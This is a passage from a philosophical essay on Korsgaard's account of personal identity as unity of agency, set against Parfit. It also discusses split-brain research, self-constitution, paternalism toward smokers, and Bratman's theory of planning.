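Korsgaard bases her argument on what people choose rather than on the fact that Helen's body lasts from twenty to seventy, since that body might house a series of agents, each unified only long enough to make a decision. Most of the things that matter to people, such as careers and friendships, take time, and even the dull things they do for their health make sense only if they expect to be around later. People also think of their activities as connected parts of a plan of life. Helen studies contract law tonight because she plans to practise it herself. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that a person leads one life because she is one person.

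Korsgaard adds in a footnote that Helen's reason for wanting a long career cannot be that she expects to live a long time, since her continuing as one person is supposed to depend on ends like the career. The career has to be worth having for other reasons, and it then gives her a reason to survive. Korsgaard takes this point from Bernard Williams.

However, long projects do not always need a single agent. The masons who laid the foundations of medieval cathedrals would never see the roof, but others continued their work. Helen's life might likewise be the work of a succession of agents. Korsgaard supposes that a series of rational agents occupies one body. Each needs the later ones to finish what it starts and the earlier ones to leave it something to work with, if together they are to have any kind of life. Since they share a body and want long-term plans and relationships, they had better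 cooperate.

She then withdraws the picture as misleading, and this is the most important turn in the paper. Anyone who asks why the present self should cooperate with later ones has assumed that the present self already has reasons independent of theirs. Korsgaard thinks it has none. To choose anything, a person has to identify with something that gives her reasons, and this need not be anything in the present. Helen's reason for reading about contracts tonight comes from the lawyer she means to become. If we took away everything about Helen that refers to her future, no self with interests confined to this evening would remain. Even crossing the road for a coffee takes her a little way into the future. Korsgaard concludes that a merely present self, considered as an agent, has no clear content.

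This is her reply to Sidgwick, who asked why one part of a series of feelings should care about another. A feeling may last only a second, but nothing that lasts only a second can ask for reasons. Her argument is also a good reply to Van Oosterum. He is right that every choice is made at a particular time, but it does not follow that the chooser exists only at that time. Similarly, when a parliament ratifies a treaty on a particular day, the treaty binds a state that existed before that day and will exist afterwards.

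It is less clear how well the argument works against Parfit. An "earlier self" in his sense may have lasted for twenty years, long enough for a degree, a marriage and a career, so Korsgaard cannot dismiss it on the ground that an agent needs a future. She can reply that real plans continue across the lines Parfit would draw between selves, as Helen's career continues through the years in which her youthful opinions and memories fade. But a chain of overlapping plans looks like a practical version of psychological continuity, and Parfit never denied that continuity lasts a lifetime, but said that connectedness matters as well.

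Korsgaard writes, cautiously, that people need to identify with their future to the extent that they regulate their choices by something like a plan of life. Helen therefore needs to identify with herself at forty-five, but she may not need to identify with herself at seventy, since an ambition to practise law doesn't require a comfortable retirement. The smoking boy needs to identify with his future ill self only if he has plans that reach as far as his illness, since lighting a cigarette involves only about the next five minutes of his life.

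### Nations, states and series-persons

Parfit could object that if persons are units only because they need to coordinate, then their unity is as shallow as he claimed, and the units need not be individual human beings, since people could also act in groups. Korsgaard replies that people often do act in groups. When a group needs to act as one, she argues, it makes itself into a kind of person, such as a corporation, so there are agents of several sizes.

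Parfit compared persons to nations, whose existence consists only in their citizens living together in certain ways on their territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. In her usage, a nation is a historical or ethnic group with a shared past and traditions, and a state is what the members of such a group create when they adopt a constitution. They agree on how to settle conflicts, make decisions, deal with other states and plan for the future, and they treat the decisions of certain people or bodies as the decisions of all. For practical purposes, people must treat the identity of a state as more definite than that of a nation, though they need not believe in an invisible entity beneath the citizens.

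Historians can treat it as a matter of degree whether the French of today are the same nation as the French of 1800. But a bank that has lent money to the French state needs a yes or no answer on whether the state still owes it. The debt also does not shrink as the citizens who were alive when the state borrowed the money die. If a person is like a state, Helen's obligations and entitlements need not fade just because her memories do.

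The comparison also helps Parfit. A state can borrow heavily, spend the money on its present citizens and leave their grandchildren to repay it. The grandchildren have a grievance even though it is still the same state. Parfit said that future selves, like future generations, have no vote. Korsgaard can show that Helen at twenty and Helen at seventy live under one constitution, but not that the constitution is fair to both.

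Korsgaard denies that practical grounds make a person's unity optional. People who share a territory urgently need to form a state, and she argues that the need for psychological functions that share a body to form a person is even more urgent. The human body is therefore the basic kind of agent, and her argument supports a physical criterion of identity, though one that depends on technology. She borrows a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a society that replicates each member in new matter once a year after the age of thirty. The replication prevents ageing, so barring accidents and incurable diseases these "series-persons" might live for ever. They could carry out plans and keep up friendships across many bodies, so Korsgaard counts each series as one person.

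Korsgaard does not extend this argument to Williams's case of many copies of one person existing at the same time. The copies would not necessarily lead a common life, so together they are not a person. The same reasoning would apply to Lefty and Righty. They have two bodies and nothing forces them to agree, so they have two lives to lead from the moment they wake. Korsgaard can therefore accept Parfit's verdict that neither man is the original without concluding that the case shows what matters in ordinary survival. In her view, the practical necessity comes from the conditions in which people actually live, and imaginary technology does not affect it.

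### Consciousness as coordination

Korsgaard expects many readers to feel that all this misses what is unsettling in Parfit. They are troubled less about their plans than about the inner life that seems to be theirs alone. Parfit wrote that when he believed in the further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year towards darkness, and that the walls vanished when he changed his mind. Korsgaard thinks this captures how people usually picture consciousness, as a lit place where they think and remember, and from which they look out at the world. Memory then seems to give direct access to an earlier stretch of the tunnel, when it is really one way of knowing what happened. The lit place also seems to need an occupant. This makes a patient with a divided brain baffling, because either one person is in two places at once or two people share one body.

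Parfit held that the unity of consciousness needs no deep explanation. Several experiences can be "co-conscious", meaning that a person is aware of them together in a single state. In split-brain patients, some experiences are not co-conscious. Korsgaard thinks this is nearly right, but objects that the word "experiences" suggests a set of items to be counted and then tied together. She would rather talk about activities, such as looking, listening, remembering, reading and moving about. On her view, consciousness is a feature of these activities, not a precondition for them. An animal stalking its prey knows, in a practical sense, what it is doing. It is aware of a scent and of the grass bending under its feet, but it isn't observing itself stalk.

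For Korsgaard, the unity of consciousness is the ability to coordinate such activities. Coordination requires communication between whatever performs them, but not a single subject behind them all. She again uses the example of a divided brain, in which the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something and the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. When Helen tries to remember a name, she regards herself as the one using her memory, just as she regards herself as the one who chooses between her desires. Korsgaard concludes that the unity of consciousness is another instance of the unity of agency.

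Pain is the obvious difficulty. Helen at twenty can dread an illness at seventy without thinking of anything she will be doing then. In her footnotes, Korsgaard points out that a pain is worse when it has lasted a long time, or when the sufferer panics or loses her sense of humour, so that people can suffer well or badly, and even being in pain is partly something they do. She also says that a person's physical pains have less to do with who she is than almost anything else in her mental life, and she connects them with the animal that each person also is. These are good observations, but a person who suffers well is still in pain. In *Experience, Agency, and Personal Identity*, Marya Schechtman (2005) agrees that the move from subjects to agents is an advance, but she does not find it fully satisfying, because unity of consciousness still seems to be required.

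### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

Korsgaard uses split-brain patients to show both that a shared body forces its parts to cooperate and that communication is enough for a unified consciousness. She relied on a 1971 essay by Nagel, and researchers have since learned much more about these patients.

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, in some people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. What a person sees to the left of centre goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In the classic experiments, patients named objects shown on the right. When an object was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but picked it out from a selection with their left hands. A patient known as Joe, shown the word "Texas" on the left, drew a cowboy hat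 with his left hand and had no idea why. According to Oxford University Press (2017), discoveries of this kind won Roger Sperry a Nobel Prize in 1981 and seemed to show that each half of a divided brain becomes a separate conscious agent.

In another demonstration, experimenters flashed a digit to Joe's left and had him guess it aloud. His left hand pointed up or down for a higher or lower number until he got it right. This looks like two agents playing a guessing game, but it may be one agent who knew the answer and had trouble saying it. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) give both readings in *Split-Brain*. The review is unusually useful because its twelve authors include researchers from opposing sides of the dispute.

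They agree that cutting the corpus callosum disrupts perception badly. Most patients cannot tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. But most can tell whether two sloping line segments, one on each side, would meet if extended, and they can see a dot appear to jump from one side to the other. Patients can also report, in words or with either hand, that something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. So when patients in the early studies said they saw nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. In an experiment from Sperry's own laboratory, patients saw faces made of two different halves. They mostly went by the right half when naming the face and by the left half when matching it to a picture, whichever hand they used.

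In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field, which is the standard finding. But across a wide variety of tasks, the patients were not generally limited to responding to things on the left with the left hand and to things on the right with the right hand or in words. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at labelling pictures on the right, whether he answered aloud or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that splitting the brain divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

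Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may be cueing each other. A slight movement of the eyes or face, too small for an observer to notice, could let one hemisphere infer where an object was or which of a few familiar items had appeared. The patients had had years since their operations to learn to do this. Other possible explanations are that deeper nerve pathways, which surgeons leave intact, carry some of the information, and that each hemisphere partly controls the arm on its own side.

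More recent evidence favours the older picture. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in NR, TJ and LJ, and had left about a centimetre at the back in BT. The researchers compared trials that one hemisphere could complete alone with trials that needed information to cross between hemispheres. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the one-hemisphere trials first in each cell.

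| Task | BT (partial) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying how many fingers the tester holds up, on the right / on the left | 4 of 4 / 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 / 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Showing where a finger was touched, on the same hand / on the other hand | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 / 3 of 8 | 26 of 26 / 4 of 30 | 3 of 4 / 0 of 3 |
| Naming an unseen object held in the right hand / in the left hand | 5 of 5 / 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 / 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

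TJ had only one trial at naming an object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there, although she had located touches on that hand without a mistake. She could not arrange four coloured cubes into a square with her right hand, and she blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns quickly.

Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto had reported, and they think that cueing may explain his results. TJ's score for locating touches is convincing, since guessing would have given her seven or eight right out of thirty. Some of the other results are weaker. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which the researchers count as failure, but he would do that well by guessing only about 6 percent of the time. He also copied all the cube patterns with both hands. In the visual tests, patients answered only in words, so the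 study did not repeat Pinto's comparison of spoken answers with answers from each hand.

BT showed no disconnection. The researchers had expected his remaining centimetre to carry visual information and little else. They tested him nearly six years after his operation, and the other three six months to three years after theirs, so his brain had had longer to adapt.

### Whether the argument depends on the experiments

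Korsgaard's claim that a shared body forces its parts to cooperate does not depend on who is right about split-brain patients. If Pinto is right, a split-brain patient is one agent with disorganised perception, and Korsgaard loses only an illustration. If Volz and Gazzaniga are right, the hemispheres cooperate by picking up each other's signals, much as in her example of the neck. BT's case also fits her claim, since it shows that a very limited line of communication can be enough.

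Split-brain patients show that the need for agreement is looser than Korsgaard suggests. On the classic reading, Joe's left hand drew a hat without any agreement from the hemisphere that controlled his speech. Although one body cannot walk to two places at once, it can do many unrelated things simultaneously. Korsgaard also says that the lack of integration comes to light only in experiments, which is hard to reconcile with her own example of the man and his wife. De Haan and colleagues mention hands that move outside the patient's control soon after surgery. They agree that patients later behave in a socially ordinary way and say they feel unchanged, but add that nobody has systematically studied their lives outside the laboratory in much detail.

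Korsgaard's account of consciousness, on which its unity is simply the coordination of activities, is more open to refutation. De Haan and colleagues describe two possibilities that might produce the same behaviour. In one, two agents with separate experiences have learned to synchronise their actions. In the other, a single agent controls the whole body but receives an unintegrated stream of experience, like a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. On Korsgaard's account, it is hard to see how these could differ in the number of conscious subjects. Most of the researchers think the number of subjects is a real question that the evidence cannot yet answer. Some theories of consciousness predict two subjects, while another allows one subject to have experiences that the brain never integrates. If that last theory is correct, Korsgaard's account is wrong, because consciousness can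 be unified where coordination fails.

The review proposes a test in which researchers would ask a patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice silently by imagining something, then use a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices repeatedly failed to match, that would be strong evidence of two deliberators. This would not refute Korsgaard's claim that the two need to become one, but it would show that years of sharing a body had not been enough to meet that need.

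Her account does have an advantage with a puzzle that *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) sets out as three claims that cannot all be true: that each person has one mind, which a single integrated brain produces; that separated hemispheres have two dissociated conscious experiences; and that the experience split-brain patients report is largely unified. The paper gives up the first claim and treats the unity of the mind as only apparent. On Korsgaard's view, the other two are easier to reconcile than they look, because a patient's activities may be uncoordinated in an experiment that blocks communication but coordinated in everyday life.

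Hemispherotomy, a more drastic operation, is a harder case for Korsgaard. Surgeons cut nearly all of a diseased hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain and the body, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. It can no longer sense or move anything. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports that such hemispheres retain activity in a network of brain regions that is usually most active when a person is not busy with an outside task. This does not show that they are conscious. But if one were, it could neither contribute to the patient's decisions nor interfere with them, so it would have no practical need to unite with the rest of the brain as one agent. Korsgaard's account would then give us no reason to count its experiences as the patient's. If they were painful, though, we would surely want to stop them, whoever they belonged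 to.

### The two standpoints

After discussing consciousness, Korsgaard explains that her view is Kantian because it rests on Kant's distinction between the theoretical and practical standpoints. She regards both as legitimate and inescapable. They can seem to clash, since people find only natural causes when they study themselves but must see themselves as free and responsible when they deliberate. She thinks the two standpoints need not contradict each other, because explaining an action is a different task from choosing one.

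Parfit holds that we ascribe thoughts and actions to a subject only because of the way we talk. Korsgaard is willing to accept this as a theoretical remark, but she argues that people deciding what to do cannot think this way. They have to regard the choice as having a chooser, or it would be just another thing that happened to them. She compares the unity of the person to Kant's postulates of practical reason, which people have to assume in order to act, although theory cannot establish them. She does not claim that science could detect the chooser.

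Korsgaard argues that calling such an assumption a useful illusion takes for granted that the theoretical standpoint is the authoritative one, which is the point in dispute. She also argues that if we care about our lives as something we lead, the connections in Relation R that are made through a person's own choices matter more than those that merely persist, such as a childhood belief the person has never examined.

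### What to do for people, and what to leave to them

Korsgaard opens by describing the moral consequences of the contrast between agents and subjects. Utilitarians ask what should be done for people, while Kantians address a person who is asking what she herself should do. Kantians believe in "agent-centered" restrictions, obligations that do not depend on how good the results will be. A doctor who accepts a restriction against lying will not lie to a patient even when the lie would leave the patient better off. When Kantians do ask what should be done for others, Korsgaard says, their answer is roughly that people should be free to make their own choices and do things for themselves. She cites John Rawls's view that the utilitarian question distorts moral and political thinking because there is no agent in it.

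This view weakens Parfit's case for coercion. He appealed to morality because he thought the boy's smoking might not be irrational. But if the patient of sixty-five is the boy himself, later in the one life he has to lead, then neglecting him can be a failure of practical reason. The appeal to morality is then unnecessary, and the boy can again reply that his imprudence is his own affair. Korsgaard can also say that Parfit has treated the boy mainly as a cause of someone's later suffering, when he is also a person deciding how to live.

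But the agent who has a life to lead lasts for decades, and it does not follow that whatever the boy wants this afternoon has that agent's authority. A constitutional court sometimes strikes down a law that most citizens want, in the name of the constitution that makes them one state. Someone who took away the boy's cigarettes might claim to be acting for him in the same way. To resist this, a Kantian needs to explain why the person choosing now has the authority to decide for the whole life, and her unity over time does not explain it. The boy is also an awkward case for Korsgaard because she describes people who choose on a principle they regard as their own, and a fifteen-year-old who smokes because his friends do may not have one yet.

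## Unity as something a person has to achieve

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that even the smoking boy acts on some principle, because nobody can act without one. She also develops her 1989 argument that a person has to regard herself as one agent in order to choose at all. In the later books, she argues that being one agent is a task, which a person takes up again with every choice and can do well or badly.

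### Practical identity

Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. A hungry dog that smells meat eats it, but a hungry person can notice her hunger and ask whether it gives her a reason to eat what is in front of her. She needs a standard to answer that question.

Korsgaard thinks people get such standards from their conceptions of who they are. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing. Most people have a jumble of them. Helen is a law student, a daughter and a friend, and will later be a lawyer. She did not choose to be her parents' daughter, but on Korsgaard's account an unchosen identity becomes a person's own when she endorses it, as Cummiskey (2011) explains in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*.

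Each identity gives a person some reasons and rules some actions out. A psychiatrist, for example, does not reveal what her patients tell her in confidence, because she is their psychiatrist. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", Korsgaard takes them almost literally. Someone who betrays an identity that matters enough to her can no longer think of herself under the description that made her life worth living, and Korsgaard compares this to death. She points out that "integrity" originally meant oneness. We use the word for people who live up to their own standards because, in her view, living up to them makes a person unified.

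Most practical identities last for years, but they can conflict, as when Helen's mother falls ill on the day of an exam, and they can end, as when a lawyer retires. Helen's roles alone therefore cannot keep her unified from twenty to seventy. She has to decide what each role is worth and which should give way when they conflict.

### Acting as a whole

Philosophers often describe inner conflict as a fight between reason and passion. In her 1999 essay *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard calls this the combat model and argues that it makes little sense. If an action is just what happens when the stronger force wins, it is hard to see how it differs from a blush or a twitch. And if the person picks the winner, we need to know who she is, apart from her reason and her passions, and on what grounds she picks.

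Korsgaard prefers Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. The citizens ask for things, the rulers decide whether to grant them, and the soldiers carry out the decision. Likewise, appetite proposes a drink, reason accepts or refuses, and spirit, Plato's third part of the soul, carries out the decision despite distraction or fear. This happens even without conflict, since a thirsty person who drinks has still agreed to drink.

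Sparta goes to war if a Spartan soldier attacks an Athenian on its rulers' orders, but not if a Spartan does so on his own initiative. In the same way, a movement counts as Helen's action only if it results from the procedure by which she makes decisions. It then comes from "the person as a whole", and she is its author. If a craving bypassed this procedure and moved her hand, the movement would be something that happened in Helen rather than something she did, and it would make no sense to ask for her reasons.

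Some critics discussed by Pendlebury (2025) object that Korsgaard's image of stepping back from a desire makes desires look like alien impulses, unconnected with a person's own mind. Several of them doubt that she intends this, and her comparison with a city suggests that they are right. Desires belong to a person as the citizens who petition for a road belong to their city. Reason has the job of deciding for Helen, but it is only one part of her.

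By acting in this way, a person does what Korsgaard calls self-constitution. When Helen thinks about what to do and then does it, she unites her desires, judgement and resolve in a single system, and so makes herself into something that can be the author of an action. Korsgaard answers the worry that Helen would have to exist before she made herself by comparing her to a living thing. A giraffe keeps itself in existence as a giraffe by eating leaves, and it never finishes doing so. In *Constitutivism and the virtues* (2019), Korsgaard says that the principles governing action arise from the nature of agency itself, and that a person makes herself both an agent and the particular agent she is by conforming to them.

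### Willing for one occasion only

Korsgaard's main argument that deciding requires a principle is about what she calls particularistic willing. This would be deciding to do something on one occasion with no implications for any other occasion.

Suppose Helen is at a party and has a class at nine the next morning. She wants to stay, but she also wants to be awake in class. She decides to go home at eleven. On Korsgaard's account of deliberation, Helen has to settle the matter by a principle she regards as her own, such as that an early class is a reason to leave by eleven.

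Now suppose Helen tries to decide for tonight only. She will go home because she has an early class, but she will not count an early class as a reason on any other night, however similar. She cannot think of herself as someone who acts on desires of this kind, because she has refused to commit herself to any kind. She can say only that she is acting on the desire she is acting on, which Korsgaard thinks is empty. Nothing then distinguishes Helen from that desire, or from whichever desire moves her tomorrow. Over a week there would be no Helen who had these desires, only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

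The argument extends over time because a principle applies again whenever the same circumstances recur. The following Wednesday there is another party, and Helen has another class in the morning. If last week's decision committed her to a principle, she now has to go home at eleven or find a reason not to. If a friend is crying in the kitchen, she may find one and revise the principle to leaving by eleven unless a friend needs her. Korsgaard calls principles held in this way "provisionally universal". They differ from rules of thumb, which people can break without revising anything. But if Helen stays every week because she feels like it, we may start to doubt that she ever decided anything. Perhaps her desire to be awake for class was just stronger that one time. Wallace (2001) sums up Korsgaard's view by saying that to choose an action is, in effect, to accept a law about which features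 of one's circumstances give one reasons.

The argument puts very little limit on what the law may be. Someone who always does what she most wants can have the principle that her strongest desire is a reason. The smoking boy may hold that whatever his friends do is worth doing. If Helen skips her pension on the principle that money now is worth more than comfort later, she commits herself to reasoning the same way at forty-five, but not to caring about the woman she will be at seventy. To show that she must care, Korsgaard needs the further argument that a person must treat her reasons at other times as having a claim on her now. Korsgaard develops this argument through Parfit's example of a young Russian idealist.

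Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of *Self-Constitution*, doubts that even this much follows. He takes a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother has concluded that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption. When she has to sign the papers, she cannot do it, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has not reconsidered the reasons. She does not wish that other mothers would do the same, or even that she would feel this way about some future child. She wants to act on this desire now, much as her child wants his own blanket and not an identical one. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she acts.

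Garnett also asks why a principle should be any different from a desire about which desires to act on. Korsgaard can say that a person can always step back from such a desire and see it as one more force at work in her. But a person can step back from a principle too. Korsgaard has suggested that a person can step back no further once she reaches principles without which nobody could act. Garnett points out that Korsgaard cannot rely on this here, because the argument was supposed to show that there are such principles.

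A Kantian can answer the adoption case by appealing to practical identity. Being this child's mother is plausibly a description under which the woman values herself, and her refusal to sign the papers expresses that identity. The refusal also commits her in the future. If the agency sends the papers again next week and nothing has changed, she will expect herself to refuse again. If she signed them without a thought, we would wonder whether she had decided anything the first time. Garnett is right that none of this requires a law for all mothers. But the dispute with Parfit is about one person over time, so the Kantian needs only the claim that deciding commits a person to something later.

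### Doing it badly

If every action has to come from a principle that unifies the person, bad actions seem impossible, because anything too disordered would not be an action. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so a leaking roof makes it a bad house, whereas blocking the neighbours' view of a lake does not. Someone who builds a leaky house is still building a house, but doing it badly, and if he does it badly enough, the result will not be a house. Korsgaard thinks the purpose of deliberating is to unify a person, so an action that fails to unify the person is defective as an action.

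One of Korsgaard's examples is Harriet, a modern version of a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet has a normal mind and all the rights of a citizen, but whenever she faces an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Nobody makes her ask, so she governs herself, but she does it badly because she takes her law from someone else.

Plato ranked people by what rules them. Below the just person he put those ruled by honour, by prudence, by whatever they happen to want, and last of all by a single obsession. Korsgaard objects that honour, prudence and passing desire hold a person together only with some luck. Her example of someone ruled by passing desire is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop draws him in, but before he gets to it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise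 in the bar gives him a headache, and he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. He accomplishes almost nothing, despite doing what he wanted at every point. His desires might have fitted together on another evening, but only by accident. Jeremy is an agent, since he makes choices, but he is less fully an agent than someone who can carry them out.

Garnett replies that Jeremy never breaks his principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time. The same evening could happen to someone with admirable principles. Suppose that Jeremy is in love with Neil, and that the book is a rare edition he has been hoping to give his father. He then has a good reason for each change of plan and still ends up at home with a headache.

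Garnett thinks Korsgaard conflates two kinds of unity. A person has unity in a thin sense if she has any procedure at all for making decisions. The argument against particularistic willing is about this thin unity, which Jeremy has. The unity he lacks is more substantive and comes in degrees, and Korsgaard would need a separate argument to show that agents as such must aim at it. Many things are no worse for lacking some kind of unity. For example, the architect Frank Gehry designed his own house so that its parts would clash, and republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions.

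The difference between Jeremy and the admirable student may not show until the next morning. The student gave up his revision for the sake of his father and Neil, but he still thinks the exam is worth passing and may get up at five to work. Jeremy's abandoned aims no longer influence him, and he will study only if he feels like it. So people can be more or less unified over time, depending on how much their earlier decisions count when they decide again. This does not fit Plato's ranking, however, because people with a single obsession will have plenty of this unity. Korsgaard compares them to psychotics who organise everything around a delusion and lose touch with reality, and she admits that she has only sketched what is wrong with them.

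### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch grants for the sake of argument that agents have to constitute themselves. He then imagines someone who does not care about being an agent and would be happy as a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without the aim of constituting itself. Such a creature may fail to meet the standards of agency, but Enoch asks why that should bother it. Someone who pushes chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but this is a criticism only if he had some reason to play chess.

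Korsgaard answers that agency, unlike chess, cannot be given up. Someone who decides to do nothing has still made a decision. Asking why one should be an agent also means looking for a reason to live one way rather than another, which only agents do. Enoch anticipated this reply with the example of a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day. The prisoner cannot get out of the game, but he may still have no reason to try to win.

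Korsgaard's answer seems good enough for someone who asks, as Sidgwick did, why she should care about her own future. Anyone who asks this is already deliberating, and so is in the position Korsgaard describes. But only thin unity is inescapable. Jeremy can admit that he cannot stop choosing and still ask why his choices should fit together from one hour to the next. One good reason is that otherwise he will never pass an exam, but that reason depends on his wanting to pass exams rather than on his being an agent.

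### Deferring to a divided person

If badly unified people are less fully agents, a paternalist can argue for interfering with them without mentioning future selves. Suppose a smoker resolves every Sunday to quit and buys cigarettes every Monday. His doctor might say that she defers to patients because they are agents, that this man is only partly an agent, and that she therefore owes him only partial deference. By the same reasoning, she would owe more deference to patients with orderly life plans than to indecisive ones, which most people would find offensive.

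The best Kantian answer is to distinguish having an office from filling it well, as Korsgaard does when she discusses cities. The winner of an election holds the office even if a rival would have been better at the job, and an acquittal stands even if evidence of guilt turns up afterwards. Such results have authority even when people know they are bad. Korsgaard thinks people accept them because no group can act together unless its members accept the results of its procedures. She does not apply this distinction to doctors and patients, but it extends to them naturally. Deciding how to live is the smoker's job, even on Mondays. He can unify himself only by making decisions, so it would be strange to make unity a condition of his right to make them.

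Nobody else can do this for him either. If the doctor takes away his cigarettes, he will stop smoking, but he will not have decided to stop, and he will be as divided as before. Like Harriet, he will have someone else running his life, although Harriet asked to be directed. The doctor could still offer him a treatment for the craving to make it easier to act on his own decision.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard gives a deeper reason why the smoker's standing should not depend on his success. She argues that beneath all their other identities people have an identity as human beings, creatures who need reasons to act and live. She thinks that anyone who values herself as a friend or a lawyer has to value this identity too, because it is why she needs the others. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) takes her to hold that people can confer value on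 their projects simply because they are rational animals. The smoker is as much a rational animal as anyone. Critics have objected that what makes valuing possible need not be valuable itself. Korsgaard has since argued that she does not need to deny this in general, because valuing a person means treating their choices as worth pursuing, and people already treat their own choices this way.

This answer protects the smoker, but only by making his authority independent of how unified he is. The doctor respects the smoker's ability to weigh reasons and decide, which he could have even with very little connection to himself at seventy. There must also be a lower limit, because a delirious man who pulls out his drip has not made any decision, even a bad one, for his doctor to defer to.

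### People who are passive or dependent

Soran Reader objects to identifying persons with agents. In *The Other Side of Agency* (2007), she argues that philosophers have built a flattering picture of persons out of action, capability, choice and independence, each of which presupposes its opposite. People who act also have things happen to them, their capabilities have limits, they choose among options they did not choose, and they become independent only by depending on others. Reader concludes that this passive side has an equal claim to be part of what makes someone a person. Her objection seems especially damaging to the idea that agency comes in degrees, since a serious illness can leave someone with very little power to act, and nobody should conclude that they have become less of a person.

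Korsgaard has a partial reply, because she has always said that a person is a subject of experiences as well as an agent. In *The Sources of Normativity* she also argues that people have obligations to other animals, which do not deliberate, so she does not limit concern to agents. She can also allow for a good deal of dependence on others. She says that friends, spouses and fellow citizens can unite their wills, and that their joint decisions sometimes have authority over what each of them does. A patient who works out with her husband whether to have an operation is not like Harriet, who defers to Emma because she is afraid to think for herself.

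These replies show that Korsgaard need not look down on people who are passive or dependent, but they do not explain what makes such a person one person over time. Suppose Helen develops severe dementia at eighty and can no longer make plans or weigh reasons. She still feels the cold and enjoys songs she knew as a girl. Korsgaard's argument does not explain why these experiences are Helen's, because it starts from the need to decide and act. Helen's nurse cannot leave her to make her own choices, so the nurse has to ask what should be done for her, the question Korsgaard associated with utilitarians.

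## Plans, stories and agents larger or smaller than a human being

Korsgaard thinks that a person has to unify herself to act at all. Several other philosophers agree that people are unified over time largely by what they do, but they explain this through plans, life stories or shared commitments rather than Kant's ideas. Some also doubt that a human being must be exactly one agent for exactly one lifetime.

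### How a plan ties one day to another

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people don't decide everything at the last minute. One reason is that deliberating takes time, so it helps to do it before the moment for action. The other is that people need to coordinate what they do on different days, and to coordinate it with what other people do.

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because he has not decided how to get to the airport, and it will fail if he does not decide in time. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to see an old friend then, so he rules it out without considering its merits. He then chooses between a taxi and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. By planning ahead, he has given himself a question to answer and excluded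 some of the answers. His spouse can also plan to meet him when he lands.

An intention is of little use for this if one keeps reconsidering it. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no reason to act on once her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks intentions should be more stable than that. He imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If the theatre had closed, he would have to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. If he had learned that a favourite actor was in the play, he would have no reason to reconsider.

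The higher price falls in between. Reopening the question is worthwhile only if he would change his mind and the gain would outweigh the effort of thinking it through and rearranging whatever depends on it. Suppose the concert would now be better by an amount he values at $5, but rethinking the evening would take time and trouble he values at $8. He can then reasonably stay at the theatre, although he would have picked the concert if he had known the prices from the start.

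Nobody can calculate at every turn whether a decision is worth reconsidering, so people rely on habits. Bratman considers it reasonable to stick to a decision if the habit that leads one to do so serves one's desires well enough in the long run. One benefit he includes is that other people are readier to make plans with someone reliable. But a person who can plainly see that she would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, ought to do so unless she has reason to distrust her own judgement. If she stuck to the decision anyway, she would be guilty of what J. J. C. Smart, criticising some utilitarians, called rule-worship. Bratman suspects that the designer of an artificial planner could leave this exception out and build in whichever strategies work best overall. The difficulty arises only for an agent who has to justify both her rules and her particular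 acts to herself.

When Bratman gets into the taxi on Sunday, he carries out a decision he made days earlier, and when he made it he expected to do something of this kind. Parfit counts links like this as psychological connections. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that plans bring about connectedness and continuity in the spirit of Locke's account of identity. Someone who makes and follows plans creates more of Relation R. A Reductionist can therefore accept that agency helps to unify a life without a premise about how a person must regard herself when she chooses.

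Bratman thinks that governing one's life over time takes more than governing it at each moment. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and who thinks the two options are too different to compare. The young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and goes to fight. Each decision rests on something he cares about, so he governs himself both times. But he had no new reason to change his plan, and Bratman says that he therefore governs his life over time less fully than if he had kept to his first decision.

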